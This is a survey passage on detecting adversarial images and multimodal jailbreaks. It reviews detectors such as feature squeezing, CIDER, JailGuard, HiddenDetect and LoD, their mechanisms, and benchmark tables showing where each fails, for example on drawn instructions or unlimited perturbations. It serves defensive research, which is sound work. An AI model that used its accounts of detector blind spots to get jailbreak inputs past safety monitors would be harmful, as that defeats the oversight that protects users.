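| Feature squeezing | How much the output changes when the image loses fine detail | No. Broad areas of colour survive the loss |
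| Kernel density, LID, Mahalanobis distance | How unusual the image's features are among those of normal images | No, though a large change may well make them unusual |
| MagNet | How badly an autoencoder rebuilds the image | No. A picture without noise may rebuild well |
| Network trained on attacked images | Resemblance to the attacks in its training data | No. The attack may be of another kind |

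Many unrestricted inputs do leave one of these signals anyway. For image classifiers, several experiments show how often.

### Recoloured and retextured photographs

In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) altered ImageNet photographs with a colour attack, which repaints parts of a photograph, and a texture attack, which blends in surface texture from another image. Neither attack limits how much a pixel may change. The results still looked fairly natural. When people saw an altered photograph next to its original for three seconds, they picked the altered one as real 47% of the time for the colour attack and 43% for the texture attack, where 50% would mean they couldn't tell the two apart.

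A cruder version of the colour attack turned a grey road blue, and the classifier labelled the car on it as a tench, a kind of fish. Bhattad and colleagues suspect that the blue made the picture resemble the sea. If so, the mistake comes from a large, visible feature, which a filter that removes fine detail would leave in place.

They then passed the altered images through JPEG compression and the filters used in feature squeezing, and measured how often the classifier still made the mistake. For comparison, they did the same with two attacks that add small noise:

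| Filter | Small noise (Carlini–Wagner) | Small noise (basic iterative method) | Colour attack | Texture attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 11.5% | 12.7% | 42.6% | 32.9% |
| 4-bit colour | 12.0% | 28.6% | 38.4% | 62.8% |
| 5-bit colour | 30.5% | 86.7% | 69.7% | 89.7% |
| Median smoothing, 2 × 2 | 22.0% | 34.3% | 34.3% | 54.9% |
| Median smoothing, 3 × 3 | 14.5% | 21.6% | 40.8% | 38.9% |
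| Non-local smoothing | 18.5% | 29.3% | 54.6% | 40.6% |

Most filters stopped the colour and texture attacks less often than they stopped the small-noise attacks. Exceptions include 5-bit colour reduction, which was nearly useless against one of the small-noise attacks too.

Bhattad and colleagues used the filters to repair images, not to flag them, so these figures are not detection rates. But a single filter can trigger the feature-squeezing detector, and the 2 × 2 median filter alone stopped the mistake in about 66% of the recoloured images, while the 3 × 3 filter did so in about 61% of the retextured ones. Correcting a label often involves a large shift in probability between classes, so the full detector might have flagged many of these images. By comparison, the best single squeezer stopped 88% of the mistakes for one small-noise attack and 78% for the other. The evidence therefore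 suggests that the detector is weaker without the size limit but probably still has some use.

The colour attack's changes are smooth across whole objects, so smoothing the image hardly affects them. The size of the pixel change does not explain the difference in survival. Bhattad and colleagues tested an older attack, also without a norm limit, that moves pixels slightly instead of changing their values. Only 18% of its images survived JPEG compression and 23% to 29% survived the squeezers, close to the results for small noise.

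*AEGIS* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on vision sensors, makes a similar criticism of detectors that transform the image. It argues that most of them measure a few kinds of instability and ignore what the picture means. This is a comment on earlier work, not a test result. It also notes that methods that check whether a scene makes sense are often slow and hard to apply to new kinds of attack.

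### Rotated and shifted images

The best evidence that a classic detector can work without a size limit comes from Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*. They ran eight detectors on image classifiers for MNIST, CIFAR-10, SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet). One of their attacks rotates and shifts a picture until the classifier gets it wrong. Such a picture may differ from the original at almost every pixel, yet contains no added noise. This table gives the share of successful attacks that five of the detectors flagged, with the FPR in brackets:

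| Detector | MNIST | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 94% (0.6%) | 90% (1.8%) | 94% (5.3%) | 74% (24.1%) |
| Kernel density and dropout | 48% (0.5%) | 73% (7.7%) | 44% (3.1%) | 14% (1.0%) |
| Feature squeezing | 77% (5.3%) | 33% (5.1%) | 22% (5.1%) | 26% (5.3%) |
| MagNet, detection only | 2% (0.2%) | 15% (0.5%) | 2% (0.8%) | 0.3% (0.9%) |
| SFAD | 98% (10.8%) | 97% (11.0%) | 93% (10.9%) | 73% (16.4%) |

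LID flagged at least 90% of the rotated images on three of the four datasets, with a modest false positive rate, so removing the size limit does not defeat every detector. On Tiny-ImageNet, however, LID also flagged about a quarter of the normal images.

LID had an important advantage in this test because it was trained on images from the same attack. The detector was trained on 70% of the images and tested on the other 30%. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect can't do this. But this advantage can't fully explain LID's better performance, because the combination of kernel density and dropout had it too and did much worse. Aldahdooh and colleagues suggest that the dropout score failed because the classifiers had already seen varied copies of images in training, so their outputs stayed steady on rotated ones.

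SFAD's results support the idea that rotated images leave a signal inside the classifier. SFAD trains several extra classifiers on the main classifier's inner layers and sets thresholds on their confidence, using only normal images. It performed about as well as LID without being trained on examples of the attack, although its false positive rate was higher on three of the four datasets.

MagNet missed almost all of the rotated images. At the same threshold, it flagged 94% of CIFAR-10 images from an attack that changes colour values by 32/255 or more, so it does work when the distortion is obvious. Its autoencoders use small filters that each cover a few neighbouring pixels, and they can presumably rebuild a tilted edge about as well as an upright one. Aldahdooh and colleagues similarly attribute feature squeezing's poor results to its filters, which suit only small distortions.

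The attacker in these tests did not try to evade any detector. LID's good results therefore don't show how well it would work against an adaptive attacker, who might look for a rotation that LID misses.

### Generated images and purification

An attacker can also generate an image from scratch instead of altering a photograph. In *AdvDiff*, Dai, Liang and Xiao (2023) steered a diffusion model to generate, for example, pictures of mushrooms that an ImageNet classifier labels as something else. They tested these pictures against purification, which adds random noise to an image and then uses a diffusion model to remove it. This is meant to remove any adversarial perturbation along with the noise. Like the last stage of MagNet, purification repairs images without flagging them.

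After purification, 22% of the images from AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks limited here to 8/255, still fooled the classifier. Generated images fooled it 42% of the time when the attacker wanted one particular wrong label and 75% of the time when any wrong label counted. Two other diffusion-based attacks succeeded only about 30% of the time when any wrong label counted, so 75% is not typical of diffusion-based attacks.

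A plausible reason for the difference is that purification moves an image towards the kind of picture a diffusion model produces, and these pictures already came from a diffusion model. Dai and colleagues make the related point that existing defences assume an attack adds a perturbation to a real image.

Generated images were not always harder to handle than noisy ones when the defence was reduced colour depth, one of the filters in feature squeezing. The classifier was still wrong on 20% of the AutoAttack images, compared with 16% of the generated images aimed at one label and 53% of those aimed at any wrong label.

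Generated images also make an attack's success harder to judge. Dai and colleagues had no original photograph, so they took the correct label from the instruction to the generator. If the instruction asks for a mushroom but the image looks like something else, the classifier may be right and the attack will still count as a success. They found this happened often with an older type of generator, and used automatic measures of image quality to argue that their own method largely avoids it.

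### Detecting that an image is generated

If a generated attack image passes the older detectors, a defender could instead try to detect that a machine made it. Several detection methods do this using reconstruction error. Unlike MagNet, they treat a low error as suspicious, because a diffusion model tends to reconstruct generated images more accurately than real photographs.

*Fragile Reconstruction* (Jiang, Yi and colleagues, 2026) tested three such detectors. DIRE compares an image with its reconstruction pixel by pixel. LaRE² works with a compressed version of the image, and AEROBLADE uses only the part of the generator that compresses and restores images. Jiang and colleagues prepared a version of each detector for each of four image generators, 12 in all, and tested them on 5,000 real and 5,000 generated images per generator.

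The detectors were reliable on unaltered images from the generators they were trained on. When an attacker with full knowledge of a detector could change each colour value by up to 8/255, accuracy fell to almost 0%. An attacker who knew neither the detection method nor the generator behind its training images still reduced average accuracy to between 49% and 52%, which is chance level for a test set that is half real and half generated. In these cases the detectors tended to label every image real or every image generated, so an operator would either miss the generated images or reject the real ones.

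Jiang and colleagues attribute the problem to the weakness of the signal. They compared the change that an attack causes in a detector's features with the size of those features:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{\|\phi(x_{\text{adv}}) - \phi(x)\|_2}{\|\phi(x)\|_2}.$$

Here $\phi(x)$ is the reconstruction error that the detector measures for image $x$, and $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacked version. For DIRE, $\rho$ averaged about 0.9, so a change that people can't see in the picture altered the reconstruction error by almost its full size.

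Two common defences, purification and adversarial training, did little to help. Purification is meant to remove the attacker's noise, but it also removes the slight reconstruction differences that the detectors need. When Jiang and colleagues purified unattacked images, accuracy fell to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. Adversarial training left DIRE with a robust accuracy of 0% on three generators and 3.4% on the fourth. LaRE² did better, with 23% to 38% on three generators and 90% on FLUX, a recent image generator.

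*Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) also found large performance losses across several datasets and detectors. The attacks worked even when the defender combined several autoencoders and the attacker had used none of them. Each experiment used fairly few images, and according to the paper, the results may not apply to detectors that learn to classify images without reconstructing them. The 2026 evidence therefore counts against reconstruction error as a cue, but it doesn't show whether another sign of generation would be more robust.

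Even a perfect detector of generated images would be a poor jailbreak detector. It would flag generated pictures that people send chatbots for harmless reasons, and miss attacks that use a typed instruction or a real photograph of spoiled food.

### CIDER: denoising with the text in view

For multimodal models, the closest relative of feature squeezing is CIDER, which Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Cross-modality Information Check for Detecting Jailbreaking in Multimodal Large Language Models*. It also simplifies an image and checks what changes. Because a multimodal model has no fixed list of classes, CIDER looks at how closely the image matches the user's text. It runs before the multimodal model and works as follows:

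1. Compute an embedding of the text and an embedding of the image, using the encoders of LLaVA-1.5, an open multimodal model.
2. Run a diffusion-based denoiser on the image for up to 350 steps and compute a new image embedding every 50 steps.
3. Measure how similar the text is to the original image and to each denoised version.
4. Refuse the request if similarity has fallen by more than a threshold in any of those versions.

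The similarity measure is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Write $E_T$ for the text embedding, $E_I$ for the embedding of the original image and $E_I^{(j)}$ for that of the $j$-th denoised version. The score is

$$s = \max_j \left[ \cos(E_T, E_I) - \cos(E_T, E_I^{(j)}) \right].$$

In an invented example with a threshold of 0.03, a harmful request has a similarity of 0.20 to a noisy image. After denoising, the lowest similarity is 0.14. The fall of 0.06 exceeds the threshold, so CIDER refuses the request. With a clean photograph, the similarity might fall only from 0.12 to 0.11, so the request would reach the model.

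The method depends on optimised noise carrying some of the meaning of a harmful request. Xu, Qi and colleagues tested this with 40 harmful requests, five attacked images and five clean ones. For almost every request, the attacked images were closer to the text than the clean images were. But the similarities varied so much between requests that no single cut-off separated the two groups. The drop in similarity after denoising separated them better because it compares each image with its own denoised version.

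Many denoised images still produced a jailbreak when Xu, Qi and colleagues gave them to the model with a harmful request. CIDER therefore refuses the request instead of passing on the denoised image. A variant that did pass on the denoised image hardly reduced ordinary performance but gave much weaker protection.

In the main test, CIDER flagged 79.7% of 800 pairs, each with a harmful request and an attacked image. It flagged 81.4% with a different collection of requests, and 93.9% with images from ImgJP, another noise attack. On LLaVA-1.5, the attack success rate fell from 60% to 0%, so the attacks CIDER missed, about a fifth of the total, evidently did not work on that model. On MiniGPT-4, another open model, the success rate fell from 57% to 9%.

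Xu, Qi and colleagues also tried replacing the diffusion-based denoiser with non-local smoothing, the type of filter feature squeezing uses. Attack success barely changed on three models but rose from 0% to 8.1% on LLaVA-1.5. So a classic image filter can still be useful for multimodal models, at least against noise.

The main drawback was in ordinary use, where scores on MM-Vet, a test of everyday skills with images, fell by about 30% overall. One possible reason is that Xu, Qi and colleagues set the threshold to let 95% of clean images pass when paired with harmful requests. An ordinary question is often about what the picture shows, so its similarity to the image may start higher and fall further as denoising removes detail. This would produce more false alarms than the nominal 5%, although Xu, Qi and colleagues did not test this explanation.

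### MMJ-Bench and the choice of attacks

CIDER's developers chose the attacks in their own tests. *MMJ-Bench* (Weng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences under one set-up, using 200 harmful requests, six kinds of attack and six open multimodal models from four families. Three of the attacks use drawn text or generated scenes, and the other three use optimised noise. One of the noise attacks was tested with the noise limited to 16/255, limited to 64/255 and unlimited. The benchmark used a classifier from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests for testing models, to determine whether an attack had succeeded with each defence in place.

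The results for CIDER show attack success before and after adding the detector:

| Model | Noise, limit 16/255 | Noise, limit 64/255 | Noise, no limit | ImgJP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 58.5% → 0% | 51.0% → 0% | 48.5% → 0% | 57.0% → 3.1% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 33.5% → 7.5% | 33.5% → 18.1% | 33.5% → 5.0% | 30.5% → 5.6% |
| Qwen-VL | 13.0% → 1.3% | 13.0% → 1.3% | 9.0% → 0.6% | 11.0% → 0% |
| InstructBLIP | 38.0% → 0.6% | 47.5% → 5.0% | 45.5% → 2.5% | 43.0% → 0.6% |
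| MiniGPT-4 7B | 27.5% → 6.9% | 30.5% → 16.9% | 37.5% → 7.5% | 51.0% → 2.5% |
| MiniGPT-4 13B | 48.5% → 9.4% | 44.0% → 30.6% | 65.0% → 1.3% | 60.0% → 4.4% |
| Average | 36.5% → 4.3% | 36.6% → 12.0% | 39.8% → 2.8% | 42.1% → 2.7% |

CIDER worked as well without a limit on the noise as with a tight one. Its results were weakest when the limit was 64/255, especially on the larger MiniGPT-4. As with the detectors that Jing and colleagues tested, the size limit seems to matter little when the attack is optimised noise.

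Weng and colleagues did not test all four defences on the same attacks. They ran CIDER only on the four sets of noise images in the table. They ran AdaShield, which adds a protective instruction to the prompt, only on the drawn and generated images because its developers had designed it for those. AdaShield reduced average attack success from 25.1% to 0.9% on FigStep, which draws the request as text, and from 22.2% to 2.0% and 26.4% to 2.8% on the other two attacks of this kind. The results for CIDER and AdaShield cannot be compared directly because they have no attack in common, though both look strong. Only two defences were tested on every attack: JailGuard, which compares the model's answers to altered copies of an input, and VLGuard, which retrains the model on safety examples.

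CIDER also reduced ordinary performance in this study. The drop in MM-Vet scores ranged from about 14% on LLaVA-1.6 to about 51% on InstructBLIP. Weng and colleagues conclude that the detector may be rejecting many clean images. Two of CIDER's developers co-wrote the study, so it is not fully independent of the original.

In an earlier version of the study, Weng, Xu and colleagues (2024) also sent the harmful requests with no image and with a blank image. The average success rate, measured with the same HarmBench classifier, was 22.6% with text alone and 39.9% with a blank image. The blank image did about as well as the optimised noise, which averaged between 36.5% and 42.1%. On these older models, much of the noise's effect may therefore come from the presence of any image. A blank image has no noise to remove, so CIDER's signal would probably be absent, but neither version of the study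 tested this.

### Drawn instructions and harmless pairs

Xu, Qi and colleagues say CIDER's effect on jailbreaks other than optimised noise is uncertain. For text drawn in an image, they suggest optical character recognition, which converts the words into text that a filter can process.

CIDER will probably miss many drawn instructions. A large, clear sentence should remain legible after moderate denoising, so the image's meaning and its similarity to the typed text should change little. The typed text may also be bland, and similarity to bland text reveals little about harm. Stronger denoising might blur the letters and cause a larger change, but it would do the same to a harmless receipt or screenshot. In the original tests, CIDER had little effect on MM-Vet tasks that involve reading text in images, which suggests that harmless text seldom triggers it.

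Later studies have used CIDER more widely. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses it as a baseline in a comparison that includes instructions drawn in images. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) also uses CIDER as a baseline, along with MirrorCheck, which adapts the idea of reconstruction error. MirrorCheck uses a multimodal model to describe the image, generates a new image from the description and measures how similar the two are. If noise makes the model describe a cat as a dog, the new image shows a dog, and the mismatch reveals the attack. A drawn instruction may not cause a mismatch if the model describes it correctly and the generator can reproduce the image.

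CIDER and MirrorCheck are adaptations, however. Nobody appears to have published a test of feature squeezing, MagNet, kernel density or LID in its original form on multimodal jailbreaks that use drawn instructions or harmless image–text pairs. This may be partly because feature squeezing compares class probabilities and kernel density needs a predicted class, and a chatbot produces neither. The results on recoloured, rotated and generated pictures are only indirect evidence, because in all of them the classifier mislabels the picture.

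In a semantic jailbreak, the model may correctly recognise the contents of the picture. If a user submits a photograph of spoiled food and asks how to serve it, the model can recognise the food correctly both before and after squeezing. An autoencoder trained on ordinary photographs should rebuild the picture normally, and the picture's features should lie among those of other food photographs.

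## Detectors that use the target model's answers and internal states

Even when a jailbreak image looks ordinary, a detector can examine how the target model, the one under attack, reacts to it. The detector can alter the input slightly several times and check whether the model's answers change. It can also read the model's internal states, the numbers computed before the model answers, which may contain signs of a harmful request even if the model complies.

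### Answers that change when the input changes slightly

JailGuard sends the target model several altered copies of an input and compares the answers. It relies on the assumption that attacks are more fragile than ordinary requests (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, *JAILGUARD*, 2023). Many attacks depend on an elaborate template or on noise found through a long search, and a small alteration can break them. The model may then refuse one altered copy and comply with another, whereas its answers to altered copies of a harmless question should stay much the same. Feature squeezing relies on a similar idea, but JailGuard compares whole answers instead of class probabilities, which a chatbot does not produce.

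The detector works as follows:

1. Make $N$ altered copies of the input, typically eight. For each copy of an image, JailGuard picks one of three alterations at random: blurring (with probability 0.45), rotation (0.34) or reduced colour depth (0.21).
2. Send each copy to the model and convert each answer into an embedding $V_i$.
3. Measure how similar each answer is to every other answer, and how much these patterns of similarity differ.
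4. Flag the input if any difference reaches a threshold $\theta$, or if all the answers are refusals.

The measure in step 3 has three parts:

$$S_{ij} = \cos(V_i, V_j), \qquad Q_i(k) = \frac{S_{ik}}{\sum_m |S_{im}|}, \qquad D_{ij} = \sum_{k=1}^{N} Q_i(k) \ln \frac{Q_i(k)}{Q_j(k)} .$$

$S_{ij}$ is the similarity between answers $i$ and $j$. $Q_i$ lists answer $i$'s similarities to all the answers, rescaled to add up to 1. $D_{ij}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is 0 when they are identical. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues set $\theta$ to 0.025 for images sent to MiniGPT-4 and 0.02 for text sent to GPT-3.5.

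In an invented example with three copies, the model complies with the first two and refuses the third:

| | Similarity to answers 1, 2 and 3 | Rescaled to add up to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1.0, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.455, 0.409, 0.136 |
| Answer 2 | 0.9, 1.0, 0.3 | 0.409, 0.455, 0.136 |
| Answer 3 | 0.3, 0.3, 1.0 | 0.188, 0.188, 0.625 |

The divergence between answers 1 and 2 is 0.005. Between answers 3 and 1 it is 0.64, which is above the threshold of 0.025, so JailGuard flags the input. If every pair of answers had a similarity of 0.9, the largest divergence would be about 0.004 and the input would pass. At a similarity of 0.75, the divergence would be 0.029 and JailGuard would flag the input. An open-ended request, such as asking for a story about a photograph, might well produce answers that differ this much.

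Step 4 needs the separate rule for refusals because eight refusals would resemble each other closely and give a very low divergence.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on 11,000 items covering 15 types of attack. The text part contains 4,000 attacks of 12 types and 6,000 benign prompts. The image part contains 200 images with optimised noise, 200 with typed text on a blank or generated background, and 600 benign inputs. All the attacks had succeeded against GPT-3.5 or MiniGPT-4. Some are jailbreaks, and others are meant to make the model perform a different task from the one its operator intended.

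JailGuard classified 86.14% of text inputs and 82.90% of image inputs correctly. Because 60% of the items are benign, a detector that never flagged anything would already score 60%. JailGuard did better than all the earlier methods in the comparison. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues chose JailGuard's mix of alterations using 70% of the same dataset, and they warn that its performance may not carry over to unseen attacks.

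### Attacks that give steady answers

Later tests on drawn and generated images gave very different results. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* tested JailGuard on two collections of attacks. MM-SafetyBench contains typed text, generated pictures and mixtures of the two, and FigImg contains requests typed in an image. On LLaVA-1.6, JailGuard's AUROC was close to chance on both. Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, had earlier reported much better results for the same model, with the same two collections and with benign inputs from the same source:

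| Target model | Attacks | JailGuard's AUROC in *HiddenDetect* | JailGuard's AUROC in the later test |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | MM-SafetyBench | 0.859 | 0.533 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | FigImg | 0.715 | 0.522 |
| Qwen-VL | MM-SafetyBench | 0.772 | 0.750 |
| Qwen-VL | FigImg | 0.655 | 0.855 |

The near-chance results are plausible for clear semantic attacks. Large letters stay legible after slight blurring or a loss of colour depth, so the model may read the same request in every copy and comply each time. If it gives eight similar answers, JailGuard will let the input through. The same applies to the photograph of spoiled food.

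The two papers may also have run JailGuard with different settings, and its scores depend heavily on the benign inputs in the test. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested it on LLaVA-1.6 against five attacks. The average AUROC was 0.73 when the benign inputs came from SEED-Bench and 0.48 when they came from MM-Vet2. JailGuard can separate attacks from benign inputs only if the model's answers to the benign inputs vary less from copy to copy than its answers to the attacks. The benign answers probably vary less on SEED-Bench, which is a multiple-choice test, than on MM-Vet2, which requires longer answers.

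### Signs of refusal inside the model

A language model passes its tokens through a stack of layers (32 in the version of LLaVA-1.6 these studies used), and each layer gives every token a new list of numbers, called its hidden state. Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests, so the hidden states may contain signs of a refusal even when a jailbreak stops the model from refusing.

*GradSafe* (Xie, Fang and colleagues, 2024) uses the gradients of Llama-2, a text-only model, to detect harmful prompts. A gradient gives the direction in which the model's parameters would have to change to make a particular output more likely. GradSafe pairs each prompt with the reply "Sure" and computes the gradient for that reply. A model trained to refuse should need similar changes to answer "Sure" to different harmful requests, so their gradients should resemble one another and differ from those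 of harmless requests.

Not all parameters show this difference, so GradSafe first selects the useful ones. It treats each row and each column of the model's parameter matrices as a slice, which gives about 2.5 million slices. Using two harmful and two harmless prompts, it averages the harmful prompts' gradients in each slice to obtain a reference, $\bar{g}_k$. It then keeps a slice if the harmful prompts' average cosine similarity to the reference exceeds the harmless prompts' average by more than 1. A slice with averages of 0.8 and −0.3 qualifies, but one with 0.9 and 0.4 does not. About 12% of the rows and 3.5% of the columns pass this test. For a new prompt $x$ with gradient $g_k(x)$ in slice $k$, the score is the average similarity across the set $K$ of selected slices:

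$$s(x) = \frac{1}{|K|} \sum_{k \in K} \cos\big(g_k(x), \bar{g}_k\big).$$

With a threshold of 0.25, GradSafe flagged 95% of the 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest, a set of short test questions, and 85.6% of the prompts it flagged were unsafe. This implies about 32 false alarms among the 250 safe prompts, an FPR of about 13%. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, it flagged 67% of the unsafe ones. Llama Guard, a version of the same model trained on about 10,000 examples to classify prompts, flagged 82.5% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest and 40% of those in ToxicChat. Xie and colleagues use "unsafe" and "jailbreak" interchangeably, so these results cover openly harmful requests as well as disguised ones.

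HiddenDetect reads the hidden states directly and was designed for multimodal models. At the end of its layers, a language model multiplies the last token's hidden state by a matrix that gives every word or word fragment in its vocabulary a score for coming next. Jiang, Gao and colleagues applied this matrix after every layer, not only the last. They then measured how closely the resulting scores $h_l$ at layer $l$ matched a list of 20 words and fragments associated with refusal, including "sorry", "illegal" and "warning":

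$$F_l = \frac{h_l \cdot r}{\|h_l\| \, \|r\|},$$

where $r$ has a 1 for each word on the list and a 0 for the rest of the vocabulary.

The layers were chosen by comparing six unsafe examples with six safe ones. The range runs from the first to the last layer at which the gap in $F_l$ between the two groups was larger than at the model's final layer. On LLaVA-1.6 this gave layers 16 to 29. The detector's score is the area under the curve of $F_l$ across this range. Suppose the range has four layers. An openly harmful request with values of 0.10, 0.20, 0.25 and 0.20 has an area of 0.60, and a harmless question with values of 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.04 has an area of about 0.13. A jailbreak with values of 0.04, 0.08, 0.16 and 0.20 has an area of 0.36, so a threshold between 0.13 and 0.36 would catch it without flagging the harmless question.

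The invented jailbreak follows a pattern that Jiang, Gao and colleagues observed. In jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weaker than in direct requests and peaked in later layers, and generated images delayed the peak further. Attacks succeeded more often when the peak came later. The researchers suggest that the model must first combine the picture with the text, which leaves fewer layers for a refusal to develop.

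HiddenDetect's AUROC on LLaVA-1.6 was 0.997 for MM-SafetyBench and 0.846 for FigImg. Its performance depended heavily on the choice of layers. In a slightly simplified version of the detector, the AUROC on FigImg was 0.830 with the chosen layers, 0.640 with all layers, and 0.502 with the chosen layers left out. The six unsafe examples used to choose the layers include images in the style of both test collections, so these results are weaker evidence of how well the detector handles unfamiliar kinds of attack.

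### Position and path in activation space

A hidden state with 4,096 numbers can be treated as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions, often called activation space. If an attack consistently moves inputs in one direction in this space, a detector can measure how far an input lies along that direction. Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Efficient Adversarial Detection for Vision-Language Models via A Single Vector*, built a detector called NEARSIDE on this idea. They started with pairs of inputs, each made up of a clean photograph and the same photograph with optimised noise. Write $E_b^i$ and $E_{adv}^i$ for the last token's hidden states at the last layer for the clean and noisy inputs in pair $i$. The attacking direction is the average difference over $n$ pairs:

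$$D = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \left( E_{adv}^i - E_b^i \right).$$

The score of a new input with hidden state $E$ is $E \cdot D / \|D\|$, its position along the direction $D$. The threshold is the average score of all training inputs, clean and noisy.

Suppose the space has only two dimensions, the clean inputs average (1, 1) and the noisy ones average (4, 5). The attacking direction is then (3, 4), which has length 5. The two averages score 1.4 and 6.4, so the threshold is 3.9. A new input at (2, 4) scores (2 × 3 + 4 × 4) / 5 = 4.4, so NEARSIDE flags it.

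Huang and colleagues also built RADAR, a set of 4,000 pairs of clean and noisy images. They kept a pair only if two judging models both classified the answer to the clean image as harmless and the answer to the noisy one as harmful. NEARSIDE was right on 83.1% of inputs to LLaVA and 93.5% of inputs to MiniGPT-4, compared with 50% for guessing.

RADAR contains only noise attacks, so these results are not evidence about typed instructions or generated scenes. The method is also harder to apply to such images. Subtracting a clean photograph from a noisy copy of itself removes the subject of the picture and leaves mainly the effect of the attack. An instruction on a blank canvas has no clean copy to subtract. A defender could instead subtract the average of unrelated harmless images, but the resulting direction would also reflect differences in subject and style.

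Manifold Trajectory Kinetics (MTK) follows an input through all the layers. Its designers argue that no single layer or direction is reliable, because the layers that reveal an attack vary between models and even between prompts. MTK compares each input with a bank of reference prompts, half of them benign and half openly harmful. At every layer, it sorts the whole bank by distance from the input and notes the positions of the benign prompts that are closest. The value for layer $l$ is the average position of the $k$ nearest benign prompts:

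$$r_l(x) = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{j=1}^{k} \text{rank}_l(b_j),$$

where $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are those prompts and $k$ is normally 10. With $k = 2$, an input whose two closest neighbours are both benign has a value of (1 + 2)/2 = 1.5. If the order is harmful, harmful, benign, harmful, benign, the value is (3 + 5)/2 = 4.

A benign prompt usually has low values at every layer. A jailbreak tends to be closer to the harmful prompts in the middle layers and to move towards the benign ones later, sometimes going back and forth. MTK passes each prompt's per-layer values to an isolation forest, which splits data at random and treats points that quickly separate from the rest as anomalies. MTK trains the forest only on benign prompts, so it needs no jailbreak examples.

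On four text-only models and ten attacks, MTK's average AUROC was 0.94. For multimodal models, its designers replaced the reference bank with 300 benign and 300 harmful image–text pairs:

| Target model | Attacks | HiddenDetect, original test | HiddenDetect, MTK paper | MTK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6 | MM-SafetyBench | 0.997 | 0.968 | 0.911 |
| LLaVA-1.6 | FigImg | 0.846 | 0.877 | 0.959 |
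| Qwen-VL | MM-SafetyBench | 0.910 | 0.774 | 0.818 |
| Qwen-VL | FigImg | 0.764 | 0.980 | 0.992 |

MTK had a higher AUROC than HiddenDetect in three of the four direct comparisons, but by at most 0.08. HiddenDetect's AUROC on Qwen-VL differs by 0.14 and 0.22 between the two papers, so the evidence that MTK is better on images is weak. Both methods clearly detect something that JailGuard misses on LLaVA-1.6.

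### Learning the pattern of safe inputs

Learning to Detect (LoD) combines a safety signal from each layer with an autoencoder. Liang, Xu and colleagues designed it to learn from data without needing examples of jailbreaks. GradSafe and HiddenDetect, by contrast, mostly do not learn from data.

The first part estimates, at each layer $l$, the probability that the input is unsafe. It uses a linear classifier on the last token's hidden state $e_l$:

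$$C_l(e_l) = \sigma(w_l \cdot e_l + b_l), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}} .$$

The weights $w_l$ and the constant $b_l$ come from training on harmless questions and openly harmful requests, each paired with a generated picture that matches the text. LoD keeps only the layers whose classifiers reach at least 90% accuracy on separate validation data. The probabilities from these classifiers form a list $S$, which Liang and colleagues call a safety concept activation vector.

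The second part is an autoencoder that learns to compress and rebuild $S$ for safe inputs only. The score is the reconstruction error:

$$\hat{S} = f_{dec}(f_{enc}(S)), \qquad \delta = \| \hat{S} - S \|_2^2 ,$$

and LoD flags the input if $\delta$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. With three layers, a safe input might have the list (0.10, 0.05, 0.02), which the autoencoder rebuilds almost exactly. An attack might have the list (0.7, 0.5, 0.2). An autoencoder that has seen only low probabilities might return (0.2, 0.1, 0.1), for an error of 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.01 = 0.42.

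Like LoD, MagNet flags inputs that an autoencoder rebuilds badly. But MagNet rebuilds the pixels, which may be normal in a semantic attack, whereas LoD rebuilds the layers' safety estimates. When Liang and colleagues gave LoD's autoencoder the raw hidden states instead of these estimates, the average AUROC fell to between 0.15 and 0.48, depending on the model.

The estimated probability of harm was lower for jailbreaks than for undisguised requests, but usually still well above the level for safe inputs. Liang and colleagues explain that the attacks are designed to change the model's final output, and so leave traces in earlier layers.

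The classifiers separated harmful from harmless inputs with over 90% accuracy as early as the fourth layer. In text-only models, this usually happens around the tenth layer, which Liang and colleagues take as a sign that pictures help the model detect harm in earlier layers. But the classifiers may instead have partly learned differences in style, because the harmless training questions come from GQA, a test of visual reasoning, and the harmful requests come from AdvBench, a list of harmful instructions. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, a revised version of the study, replaced AdvBench with another collection of harmful requests and found little change. The detector is therefore less likely to depend on one particular set of harmful requests, but the revised study used the same harmless questions.

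### Tests on attacks unseen in training

Liang and colleagues tested LoD on five attacks that it had not seen in training. Three of them, MML, JOOD and HADES, mainly change the wording or the visible picture. VAJM uses optimised noise, and UMK combines noise with added text. These are the AUROC values on LLaVA-1.6, with SEED-Bench as the source of benign inputs:

| Attack | JailGuard | GradSafe | HiddenDetect | LoD |
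|---|---|---|---|---|
| MML | 0.616 | 1.000 | 0.453 | 1.000 |
| JOOD | 0.792 | 0.858 | 0.958 | 1.000 |
| HADES | 0.781 | 0.969 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| VAJM | 0.723 | 0.768 | 0.993 | 1.000 |
| UMK | 0.734 | 0.056 | 0.931 | 1.000 |

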